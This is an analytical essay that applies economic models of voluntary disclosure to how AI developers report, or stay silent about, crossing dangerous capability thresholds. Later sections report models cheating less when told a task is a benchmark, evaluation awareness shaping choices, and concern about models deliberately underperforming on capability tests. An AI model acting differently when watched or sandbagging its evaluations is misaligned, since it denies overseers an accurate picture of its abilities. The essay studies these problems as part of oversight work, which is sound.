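Firms will disclose only if they expect the audience to punish silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender decided whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. They also asked players what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

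Senders seemed to know this. Their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those beliefs. The point about feedback matters for AI because people who follow developers seldom learn whether a model had crossed a threshold when its developer said nothing, so they get few chances to correct a habit of trusting silence.

Film releases offer a test with real money at stake. Studios normally show a film to critics before its release but sometimes refuse, and the films they withhold tend to be bad. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10–30% higher domestic box-office revenue. If audiences had drawn the right conclusion from the missing reviews, there should have been no premium.

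*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), by the same researchers, gives more detail and covers releases from 2000 to 2009. Studios withheld about one film in ten from critics before release. Critics later gave these films an average score of 30 out of 100, and none reached 67. Moviegoers were disappointed, rating them about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than films of comparable quality that critics had seen in advance.

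Brown and colleagues also fitted a model of how many steps of the unravelling argument moviegoers follow. Someone who follows none expects a film withheld from critics to be average, at the 50th percentile of quality. Someone who follows one step realises that studios would withhold only below-average films, and so expects the 25th percentile. In 2000–2005 the withheld films were at about the 13th percentile on average, but moviegoers behaved as if they were at the 25th. In 2006–2009 the true figure was about the 24th, and moviegoers behaved as if it were the 50th, which means they inferred nothing from the missing reviews. Studios withheld 6% of films in the earlier period and 18% in the later one, perhaps because they had noticed that moviegoers weren't making the inference.

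Studios choose which films to withhold from critics, so those films may have earned more for some other reason, and the researchers caution against reading the premium as cause and effect. When they compared withheld films only with similar ones that critics had seen, the estimated premium for the decade rose to roughly 35–55%, but they found no significant premium for 2000–2005 alone. They also expect that many moviegoers don't know whether critics have seen a film, in which case the problem is inattention more than bad reasoning.

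Some of AI developers' audience is probably inattentive too. Specialists compare system cards and notice missing results, but most customers and many investors probably don't. A firm that cares mainly about these customers and investors can gain from silence even if every specialist sees through it.

Credulous buyers also change what a careful observer should conclude from silence. Assuming the worst is correct only when firms expect everyone else to assume it too. If buyers in the five-firm example kept paying £300 for any machine whose seller stayed silent, the £100 and £200 firms would never disclose, and the £300 firm would be indifferent. A buyer who understood this would value a silent seller's machine at £150 or more, not £100. Similarly, films withheld from critics were poor on average but not the worst ever made.

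### No statement and explicit denial

In the strict theory, a denial that nobody can check is no more informative than silence. Grossman reasons that if guarantees are free, buyers will assume that a seller who makes a claim without one is lying, and will treat the claim as if the seller had said nothing. This is too harsh on AI developers, because those that are below a threshold often can't supply a guarantee either. A denial is informative to the extent that it is harder to make when it is false than when it is true.

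An invented example shows the difference. The starting chance of a crossing is 20%, and the assumption for now is that firms past the threshold never declare it.

| Can outsiders check denials? | Firms below that deny a crossing | Firms past it that deny a crossing | Chance of a crossing after a denial | Chance of a crossing after no statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 90% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
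| Partly | 60% | 20% | 8% | 33% |
| Not at all | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

Actual denials are probably partly checkable, since reviewers such as METR can dispute the reasons developers give for them. Based on those figures, a denial is mildly reassuring and silence is mildly worrying.

The worry assumes that firms never admit to crossing the threshold. If half of the firms past the threshold declared it and another 20% denied it, the chance that a silent firm had crossed would be 16%, slightly below the starting estimate. For a firm that denied crossing, the chance would be 8%. So whether silence is a bad sign in itself depends on how often firms admit to crossings, but it should generally be a worse sign than a denial that outsiders can partly check.

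Silence reveals the most when a firm used to report that its models were below a threshold and then stops, because its record shows that it runs the tests and is willing to publish the results. Even then, it may have stopped because its tests can no longer show whether the model has crossed the threshold. In that case, the model is probably close to the threshold and could be on either side of it.

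## Why can firms with something to hide stay silent?

Unravelling stops when some firms without bad news also stay silent, because firms with bad news can then hide among them. Economists have two standard explanations for this. Disclosing fairly good news may cost a firm more than it gains, or a firm may have no news to disclose. Both explanations yield formulas for how many firms stay silent and how bad their news is. Neither fits dangerous capability thresholds well, because frontier safety frameworks impose most of their costs on firms that admit bad news, while in the theory any firm that discloses bears them.

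In both models, firms differ in quality, and every quality between 0 and 1 is equally common. A firm always knows its quality in one model, but only sometimes in the other. A firm that knows its quality can prove it or say nothing, but it can't lie. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. For AI, quality can represent how safely an AI model is below a dangerous capability threshold, and price can represent how well regulators and customers treat its developer.

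### When disclosure costs something

Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, reviews a model that the same author published in 1983, which adds a fixed cost of disclosure to the unravelling argument. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simple version. Call the cost $c$. A firm of quality $x$ ends up with $x - c$ if it discloses. Suppose that all firms below some cutoff $T$ stay silent. Their average quality is $T/2$, so that is what buyers pay for a silent firm. A firm exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way:

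$$T - c = \frac{T}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 2c$$

If disclosure costs 0.1, the fifth of firms below 0.2 stay silent. Unravelling starts from the case where every firm is silent. Buyers would then pay 0.5, and firms above 0.6 would gain by disclosing. The price of a silent firm would fall to 0.3, so firms above 0.4 would disclose. The price would then fall to 0.2, and firms above 0.3 would disclose. The cutoff would keep falling by smaller and smaller steps, but never below 0.2.

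When a firm of quality 0.15 stays silent, buyers pay 0.1 for it. That is 0.05 too little, but proving its quality would cost 0.1, so the firm accepts the low price. A silent firm of quality 0.02 also gets 0.1, far more than it is worth. Buyers know all this and pay the right price on average, but they can't tell the two firms apart. If the cost of proving quality reaches 0.5, no firm discloses.

The cost of disclosure could be the expense of producing and verifying the information, but Verrecchia finds it more convincing to treat it as harm from competitors who learn something useful. Such harm may fade with time, which would explain why some news comes out late. If the cost halves to 0.05, the cutoff falls to 0.1 and the firms between 0.1 and 0.2 disclose. Their average quality is 0.15, while the firms that disclosed at once averaged 0.6, so late news is worse than early news but better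 than what stays hidden.

Better information may also lead to more disclosure. As *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises the reasoning, withholding more precise information does a firm more harm, so the cutoff for disclosure falls. On this view, sharper tests of dangerous capabilities should leave fewer developers silent. But Verrecchia cites models with the opposite result and calls the link between assumptions and predictions fragile, so this reasoning is weak support for any forecast about AI.

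The model also makes it hard to explain why AI developers have published frameworks that commit them to reporting. In the example, 80% of firms pay 0.1 each to disclose, yet the average price across all firms is 0.5, the same as if none of them disclosed. As Smith points out, a firm choosing its policy before learning its quality would rather commit never to disclose. AI developers must therefore expect some benefit that the model leaves out.

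### When a firm may have nothing to disclose

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't harm future earnings. Investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager without any can't prove it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed the idea further.

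Suppose that a firm knows its quality with probability $p$, and that disclosure is free. Informed firms above a cutoff $T$ disclose. The silent firms are then a mixture. A share $1-p$ of all firms is uninformed, with an average quality of ½. A share $pT$ is informed and below the cutoff, with an average quality of $T/2$. Buyers pay the average for the mixture, and a firm at the cutoff must be indifferent between that price and its true quality:

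$$T = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + pT\cdot\frac{T}{2}}{(1-p) + pT}$$

Multiplying out gives $pT^2 + 2(1-p)T - (1-p) = 0$, and the positive solution is

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

If $p$ is 0.75, then $\sqrt{1-p}$ is 0.5 and the cutoff is one third. Out of 1,200 firms, 300 are uninformed and silent. Of the 900 informed firms, the 300 below one third are silent and 600 disclose. So half of all firms are silent, and half of the silent ones are hiding something. The uninformed firms average 1/2 and the hiding firms average 1/6, so the silent firms average 1/3, which equals the cutoff, as it should.

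The formula implies that $\sqrt{1-p}$ of all firms stay silent and that $1-\sqrt{1-p}$ of those silent firms are hiding something.

| Chance that a firm is informed | Cutoff | Firms that stay silent | Silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As testing becomes routine, silence should become rarer and more suspicious. But even when 96% of firms are informed, one silent firm in five has nothing to hide, so assuming the worst about every silent firm would be unfair to some of them.

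Firms can benefit from hiding even when buyers aren't gullible. If informed firms used a cutoff of 0.2 or 0.5 instead of one third, the average quality of silent firms would be 0.35 in both cases. The cutoff of one third brings that average down to one third, the lowest any cutoff can produce, and Smith notes that the cutoff firms use generally minimises the average in this way. Buyers are therefore already as sceptical of silent firms as the facts allow.

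Outside news can prompt firms to reveal some of what they withhold. Jung and Kwon show that if investors independently learn bad news and managers then reveal that things aren't as bad as feared, the managers must have been withholding information. Suppose investors learn that a silent firm's quality is at most 0.5. With $p$ still at 0.75, the cutoff halves to one sixth. An informed firm of quality 0.25, which had been hiding, now gains by proving its quality. Similarly, an AI developer might respond to an outsider's alarming test by publishing reassuring results dated months earlier. Its model may well be safer than the outsider feared, but the developer had results when it seemed to have none.

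### Which explanation fits AI developers?

Smith suggests choosing between the models by asking whether outsiders know that the firm has the information. A company that blacks out parts of a contract in a regulatory filing knows what the contract says, so some cost of disclosure must explain the redaction. Outsiders may not know whether a drug company running a trial has results yet, so the model with uninformed firms fits that case.

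AI developers can have either reason for staying silent. If a firm redacts a result from a risk report, or leaves out of a system card a test that it ran on earlier models, the likely reason is that disclosure would hurt the firm. If it says nothing about an unreleased model, it may have no results yet. Both reasons can apply to the same firm at the same time.

Dye's model also covers firms that know their quality but can't prove it, since buyers treat them the same as firms that know nothing. For AI, the best interpretation of $p$ is the chance that a developer has a result outsiders could check. That chance probably falls as AI models get close to a threshold. The share of silent firms depends only on $p$, not on firms' overall quality, provided buyers know what overall quality to expect. Smith proves the same for qualities that follow a bell curve. If developers in general say less about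 a risk as AI models improve, the reason under Dye's model is that fewer of them have results they can prove, not that more of them have bad news.

### Who pays for disclosure?

In Verrecchia's model, a firm that discloses its news pays a cost whether the news is good or bad. Under a frontier safety framework, a firm pays the most when it admits that its model has crossed a threshold. A firm that shows its model is below the threshold also has some expenses, but it doesn't have to add safeguards.

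A burden on admitting that a model has crossed the threshold makes silence easier to interpret, even though it gives firms with bad news more reason to keep quiet. Suppose the threshold is at a quality of 0.2, so that the bottom fifth of models have crossed it, and every firm knows its model's quality. Admitting a crossing carries a burden of at least 0.1, while proving that a model hasn't crossed carries none. All firms above 0.2 then prove it, for the usual unravelling reasons. The average quality of the silent firms is 0.1, and no firm that has crossed can do better than that by admitting it. All the firms that have crossed therefore stay silent, and since no others do, outsiders can infer from a firm's silence that its model has crossed.

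The cost to firms with safe models protects a firm with a dangerous one. If proving that a model is below the threshold also costs something, some firms with safe models won't do it, and the cutoff is again twice that cost once the cost exceeds 0.1.

| Cost of proving that a model is below the threshold | Firms that stay silent | Silent firms whose models have crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | Bottom 20% | 100% |
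| 0.15 | Bottom 30% | 67% |
| 0.25 | Bottom 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 or more | All | 20% |

In the last row, all firms are silent, so silence carries no information and the chance of a crossing stays at its initial 20%. This suggests that outsiders who want silence to be informative should put at least as much effort into making safety easy to prove as into making crossings easy to admit.

Whether firms stay silent depends on how the cost of disclosure varies with the news, as well as on its size. Verrecchia describes a second model in which a rival uses the firm's good news to plan its own production, so better news costs more to reveal. Full disclosure returns, even though disclosure is still costly. In a simpler case, if disclosing costs a firm a tenth of its quality, a firm at the cutoff keeps $0.9T$ by disclosing and gets $0.5T$ by staying silent, so it discloses unless $T$ is zero. Verrecchia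 attributes the difference to the jump that a fixed cost creates in what a firm is worth when it discloses, which a cost that rises smoothly from zero doesn't create. A capability threshold also creates a jump, from no extra duties just below it to heavy duties just above. But this jump comes exactly where the bad news begins, so it separates safe firms from dangerous ones instead of mixing them.

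Uninformed firms put the mixture back. Keep the threshold at 0.2 and let 75% of firms be informed, as in the earlier example with its cutoff of one third. Out of 1,000 firms, 500 are silent:

| Silent firms | Number |
|---|---|
| Know that their models have crossed | 150 |
| Have crossed without knowing | 50 |
| Know that their models are below, but not by enough to be worth proving | 100 |
| Are below without knowing | 200 |

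So 200 of the 500 firms (40%) have crossed a threshold, twice the starting estimate, and 150 (30%) know they have crossed and are concealing it. Those 150 would stay silent even if declaring were no burden, because buyers treat a silent firm better than one that has admitted a crossing.

Frameworks therefore affect declarations only if firms have a reason to declare that both models omit, such as a reputation for candour or a penalty for silence. Where such a reason exists, the size of the burden determines how often firms act on it. If 75 of the 150 firms declared and the others behaved as before, 125 of the 425 remaining silent firms would have crossed, or 29%. Silence would be reassuring, meaning that the estimate would fall below 20%, only if more than 125 of the 150 declared. That is more than five in six of the firms that know of a crossing, a demanding standard for a voluntary policy.

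The original cost model's prediction about delay holds up best. It predicts that firms will declare a crossing some time after they discover it, closer to when the burden decreases, for example once safeguards are ready. The prediction that higher costs lead to more silence holds only for firms that have crossed a threshold and have some reason to say so. A heavier burden on those firms doesn't make firms below the threshold any quieter. The model also predicts that silence is ambiguous, but this doesn't follow if only firms that admit a crossing bear the costs. In that case, silence is ambiguous only because some firms don't know whether they have crossed and because proving safety is costly.

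### Two audiences for one statement

High capability pleases an AI developer's investors and customers but alarms regulators, whereas the discussion so far has assumed a single audience that prefers safer AI models. Many of the developer's statements are also judgements that nobody can fully check. *Strategic Accounting Disclosure* (Stocken, 2012) distinguishes disclosure models in which firms can withhold the truth but not falsify it from models of "cheap talk", in which firms can say anything without direct penalty. The two models above are of the first kind, but denials that rest on judgement are closer to cheap talk.

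Cheap talk to one audience is often worthless, but a second audience can make it credible. Suppose a developer's model is either strong or weak. If investors believe the model is strong, the developer gains 10 if it is and only 3 if it isn't, because investors soon find out. If regulators believe the model is strong, the developer loses 6 either way.

In private, both developers would tell investors that their model is strong and regulators that it is weak, so each audience should ignore what it hears. In public, the developer with the strong model gains 4 on balance by saying it is strong, while the other would lose 3 by claiming the same. Each therefore tells the truth, and both audiences can believe it. Economists call this mutual discipline.

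Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, built a fuller version of this. A firm knows how strong demand for its product is. It wants investors to think demand is high, so that it can raise a fixed sum by selling fewer shares, and a rival to think demand is low, so that the rival produces less. Raghunandan (2015), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, sets out the results. Private messages to either audience convey nothing. Public messages can be believed, but only as ranges, not exact figures. They are informative only if the sum the firm has to raise is neither too small nor too large, because otherwise one audience matters so much that the other no longer restrains the firm. The same is true in the invented example. If regulators' belief that a developer is strong lowered the developer's payoff by 2 instead of 6, both developers would say "strong" in public,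 and if it lowered the payoff by 12, both would say "weak".

Firms give ranges because they would be tempted to distort a precise claim. Verrecchia describes the basic model, in which the speaker would like the listener's estimate to be off by a fixed amount. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the most capable, and a developer, weighing its audiences, wants readers to think its model is 0.1 less capable than it is. The developer can then credibly tell them only whether the model is below or above 0.7. Readers who hear "below" estimate 0.35, and those who hear "above" estimate 0.85. A developer at exactly 0.7 would like them to believe 0.6, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either. A finer scale would not be credible, because developers just above a dividing line would report that they were below it. If the developer wanted to shift the estimate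 by 0.25 or more, readers could believe nothing it said.

The line between the two ranges depends on the firm's incentives, and it need not match the official threshold. If the threshold were at 0.6, developers with models between 0.6 and 0.7 would have crossed it and would still say "below". A careful reader should therefore take an uncheckable denial to mean that the model is not far above the threshold. (Frameworks use broad grades such as High and Critical anyway, for practical reasons, so the grades alone are poor evidence that firms are blurring anything.)

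A firm can also become vaguer when its audiences have opposing interests. *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users* (Newman and Sansing, 1993) models an established firm that reports to a shareholder, who wants accurate figures to plan spending, and to a possible competitor, who wants to know whether the market is worth entering. Without the competitor, the firm would tell the truth. *A Review of Firms' Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* (Rahman, 2012) explains that the firm still has no reason to lie if entry is so cheap that the competitor will come in regardless, or so expensive that it never will. When the competitor's decision depends on the report and its entry would do a lot of damage, the firm reports a range rather than an exact figure.

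If we replace the competitor with a regulator, the model predicts that developers will be vaguest when a clear answer would change what the regulator does. They will speak more plainly about AI models that are obviously far below a threshold, and about those so capable that the regulator will act whatever the developer says. Anthropic's denials that its models had reached its AI research threshold loosely fit this prediction, since they grew more qualified as the models improved. But honest uncertainty would produce the same pattern, and it is hard for outsiders to distinguish from strategic vagueness.

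The balance between audiences differs by risk. Crossing a threshold for biological weapons would cause more alarm than pleasure, so any developer would want to say its model is below it, and a denial that nobody can check should carry little weight. The balance is more even for cyberattack, where the ability also attracts customers, and OpenAI's declaration about Astra is what we would expect under mutual discipline. Anthropic applied its biological safeguards without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold, which is evidence against the theory, or at least a sign that something else outweighed the alarm.

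Competitors also learn from what a firm discloses. Smith argues that their response depends on whether the firm's good news is also good news for them. Evidence that the firm alone has pulled ahead may discourage them, which gives it a strong reason to publish. The firm has a reason to keep quiet if the evidence reveals an opportunity open to everyone, because that encourages competitors. A declaration that AI has doubled the pace of research could have either effect, since it shows both that the firm is ahead and that the method works.

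Regulators may respond to how much firms disclose as well as to what they disclose. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that firms disclose more when they face the threat of stricter disclosure rules, mostly just enough to prevent them. In many cases, they can prevent the rules only if some firms disclose more than others, which invites free-riding. Avoiding such rules could be part of the missing benefit that led developers to publish frameworks at all. If so, we should expect developers to disclose less when the threat of regulation recedes, and some to disclose much less than others throughout.

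### What an outsider should observe

| Explanation | Who stays silent? | What should an outsider observe? |
|---|---|---|
| Any disclosure is costly | Firms with the worst news, and some with slightly better news | Gaps where results clearly exist; late disclosures, with worse news than early ones |
| Only admitting a crossing is costly | Every firm that knows it has crossed | Proof of safety from all the others, so that silence begins exactly at the threshold |
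| A firm may have no result it can prove | Firms without results, and informed firms with bad news | Rarer but more suspicious silence as testing spreads; old results appearing after bad news from outside |
| Two audiences want opposite news | Few firms, since most say something vague | Broad categories instead of figures, and the vaguest wording where an answer would change what regulators do |

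An outsider can sometimes tell these reasons for silence apart by when a developer publishes. If it publishes a result soon after its safeguards are ready, it probably stayed silent because publishing sooner would have done harm. If it publishes soon after an outside group reports something alarming, it was probably letting outsiders assume it had no results. If every developer with a safe model could prove it and did, silence would show that a developer's model wasn't safe. This is the least realistic case in the table, since it assumes that every developer knows whether its model is safe.

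Neither standard model allows for a firm that volunteers its worst news, yet OpenAI did so about Astra, and listed companies do it too. Smith cites work finding that these models can't explain how often managers forecast bad results, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear being sued for delay. The models are therefore better at explaining why a developer says nothing instead of proving its AI system safe than at predicting how often it will disclose that the system has crossed a threshold. Estimating that frequency requires looking at what firms have done.

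## Can a firm avoid finding out that it has crossed a threshold?

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a firm has a result to disclose. But AI developers choose how much to test, and a firm that must publish bad results and act on them has a reason to test less.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

According to *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), a seller will decline to test its product only if it would have to disclose the results. A seller that can withhold a bad result loses nothing by running a free test, so buyers assume that it has tested and treat its silence as bad news. If the seller has to disclose whatever it finds, its silence suggests only that it hasn't tested.

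*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies the more realistic case in which tests cost money. Suppose 100 developers each have a model with a 20% chance of having crossed a threshold. A developer earns £100 million if customers are sure its model is below the threshold, nothing if they are sure it has crossed, and a proportionate amount if they are unsure. A test that settles the question costs £10 million, but 25 developers lack the specialists to run one.

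If developers may withhold bad results, the other 75 all test. Sixty prove that their models are below the threshold, while 15 find that theirs have crossed it and stay silent. The 25 untested developers are silent too, and five of their models have crossed. So half of the 40 silent developers have models that have crossed, and each silent developer earns £50 million. A developer that tests has an 80% chance of earning £100 million and a 20% chance of earning £50 million, an average of £90 million. Testing therefore raises its average earnings by £40 million, four times the cost of the test.

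If developers must publish every result, customers infer that a silent developer hasn't tested, and it earns £80 million. A developer that tests has an 80% chance of £100 million and a 20% chance of nothing, which also averages £80 million. Nobody will pay £10 million for that. The chance that a silent developer's model has crossed falls from 50% to 20%, but only because nobody has looked, and the 60 proofs of safety have disappeared as well. (In Polinsky and Shavell's own model a test keeps some value under a duty to disclose, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price.)

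A frontier safety framework adds further duties. If discovering that it has crossed a threshold also costs a developer £20 million in safeguards and delay, the developer ends up with an average of £76 million if it tests and £80 million if it doesn't, so it would turn down even a free test.

The argument depends on someone being able to find out whether a firm holds test results. Otherwise, the firm will test and bury the bad results despite the duty to disclose them. Polinsky and Shavell give this power to the state, which can issue subpoenas, but a voluntary framework comes with no such power. The argument also doesn't apply if firms must compensate customers for all harm, because customers then wouldn't care about the risk and the disclosure rule would make no difference to them. No developer could pay for a catastrophe, so this exception matters little here.

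The models also assume that the firm starts out knowing no more than its customers. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop that assumption. Their example is a homeowner who suspects there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to find out. If owners must show buyers the surveyor's report, and the report is useful mainly for repairing damage, those with strong suspicions don't hire a surveyor. Buyers can't tell them from ordinary owners who never bothered with a survey. A developer whose staff have watched a model improve quickly is in much the same position, so the firms whose models outsiders would most like tested may have the most reason not to test them.

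Less testing isn't always worse for society. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. But a developer that knows its model has crossed a threshold can add safeguards, so this information is worth much more to society than a better sale price. Polinsky and Shavell find that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better overall.

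Regulators could require the tests, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that they know enough to do this well. They mention that American rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI developer can likewise run every test its framework names and still learn little about whether it has crossed a threshold.

### Six ways to lack an answer

A developer that doesn't want to find out whether its model has crossed a threshold can delay testing or stop testing early. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment. The quickest compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model. A more demanding one tests for skills that experts think an attacker would need to obtain a weapon. The most demanding has people simulate much of an attack, with and without the model. The Forum acknowledges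 that quick automated tests often don't fully show what a model can do.

Outsiders can check which kinds of assessment a developer ran, when, and on which version of the model. For example, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and recorded its observations on 23 September. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. The public read these observations 47 days later, on 9 November, by which time METR had published a fuller assessment using much more internal information. Some firms give outsiders no schedule to check. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers in 2025 and found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

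A test can also understate a model's ability. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to paddo, the safeguards against cyberattack caused the gap even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. When users complained that the earlier Fable 5 had got worse, outside testers found that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to another model, Opus 4.8.

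Anyone who tests only the public version may therefore underestimate the underlying model's capabilities. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 for its own threshold assessment, which avoids most of this problem. For any system card, it is worth checking whether the developer switched off the safeguards, and which tools and how many attempts it gave the model.

Once a model passes nearly everything on a test, the test also can't distinguish a model just below a threshold from one well past it. This happened to Anthropic's quick biology tests. METR had the same trouble with its measure of how long a task AI can complete. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains.

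By that November, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. So evaluators can replace a test that has become too easy with one that models still fail, at least for now. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of their account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". An outsider can look for scores near the maximum and ask whether the developer has introduced a harder test.

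Models increasingly notice that they are being tested. To check for this, Anthropic has an investigator review transcripts of its behavioural tests, using tools that read the model's internal state. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic said almost nothing about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

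One experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rates for Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

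Both findings concern how models behave, and neither shows a model hiding a dangerous ability. For capability thresholds, the worry is that a model might underperform on purpose. METR looked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased its confidence. Outsiders can check whether a developer allows this kind of review, and whether it repeats tests after removing signs that the model is being tested.

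Some thresholds are too vague for any test to show whether a model has crossed them. The Future of Life Institute found no clear link between the thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks and particular tests or scores. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model has crossed the lower biological threshold but not the one for novel weapons. Its thresholds don't show what result would have changed that judgement. Readers can check whether a developer named such a result before testing. According to the Institute, Anthropic had at least kept a list of specific worrying capabilities, but shared it only with selected organisations.

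A numerical threshold doesn't necessarily show whether a model has a dangerous capability. The Institute reports that xAI's 2025 framework set a limit for biological and chemical risk, under which the model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. A model that could explain how to make a weapon would pass if it reliably refused to do so.

Finally, the evidence may arrive late. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR published this pilot on 30 November, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The pilot also compares only two models on one task, so it does not measure whether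 AI has doubled the pace of a whole field.

Asking staff is quicker than measuring, but their impressions of speed can be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. The tools are far better now, but the trial is still a reason to discount such impressions. When a firm denies that it has crossed a threshold, an outsider can ask how old its data are and whether they include any measurement besides the opinions of staff.

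### Is the ignorance deliberate?

Each of these gaps has an innocent explanation, since measuring what a model can do is hard for everyone. METR, which has no duties to avoid, also ran out of difficult tasks and published results about superseded models. METR's researchers had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but both they and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about what the evidence meant.

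The firms that test the most also publish the most, so most of the examples come from them. The 43% figure is public because Anthropic measured test awareness and published the result, and the gap on Terminal-Bench comes from Anthropic's own table. Ranking firms by how many flaws they admit would therefore favor those that publish nothing.

Developers also have commercial reasons to find out what their models can do. A firm that sells a model for security work or programming needs to know how well it does that work. But a developer gains little from learning that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, so if firms were choosing ignorance, we would expect their tests to be weakest there. Those tests may well be the weakest, but nobody can ethically run the full test, so their weakness wouldn't prove that firms were avoiding the answer. Anthropic's support for a long laboratory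 trial is evidence against its having chosen ignorance.

A firm that tests its models can still shape what it learns. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on certification, finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. AI developers choose most of their own tests, and a pass shows that a model met a standard but not by how much.

Most of the gaps at developers that publish detailed results seem to come from real difficulty rather than choice, though incentives probably affect which gaps those developers close first. When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether difficulty or choice is the reason, and they shouldn't assume either.

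### Ruling in and ruling out

A firm's incentive to test depends heavily on what happens if it doesn't know whether it has crossed the threshold. In the earlier example, a developer that had to publish its results lost £4 million on average by testing, because the £20 million of duties applied only if it found that it had crossed. Suppose instead that the duties apply unless the developer can rule out having crossed. Without a test, it now earns £80 million minus £20 million, or £60 million. With a test, it still averages £76 million. Testing is therefore worth £16 million, more than its £10 million cost, although the duties haven't changed.

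The incentive to test weakens as tests become less able to clear safe models. If the test can clear only half of the models below the threshold and leaves the others in doubt, the developer escapes the duties 40% of the time instead of 80%. The test is then worth £8 million, so the developer doesn't pay for it and accepts the duties. Society gets the safeguards but learns nothing about the model. Anthropic did better with biology, where it applied its safeguards as a precaution and kept looking for evidence.

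Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to rule out having crossed a threshold. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the duties attached to the AI research threshold and the 30-day deadline for analysing a risky internal model begin only once the company has reached a conclusion. This gives the company a reason to leave the question open.

Other parts of Anthropic's policy make it harder to avoid finding out. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and it shows unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, some of whom would probably notice a missing test. The reports must also cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. That rule is the hardest to escape through ignorance because it depends on how Anthropic uses the model, which the company almost certainly knows.

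A more basic objection is that tests can't rule out a dangerous ability. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make it in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. (The series represents its authors' views, not necessarily the Institute's.) They reviewed five frameworks, most of them from early 2025, and argue that a test result shows the minimum a model can do, yet developers treat it as the maximum. They say all five frameworks fail to account properly for tests that miss a dangerous ability.

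Collman and colleagues add the words they think the companies left out. Where Google DeepMind writes about models that "pose" severe risks, they insert "we assess to" before "pose". They also expect highly capable models to be able to underperform on purpose, which would make tests least reliable when a model's abilities have jumped. They want developers to estimate the chance that they have missed a dangerous ability, and to publish the number even if it is a guess.

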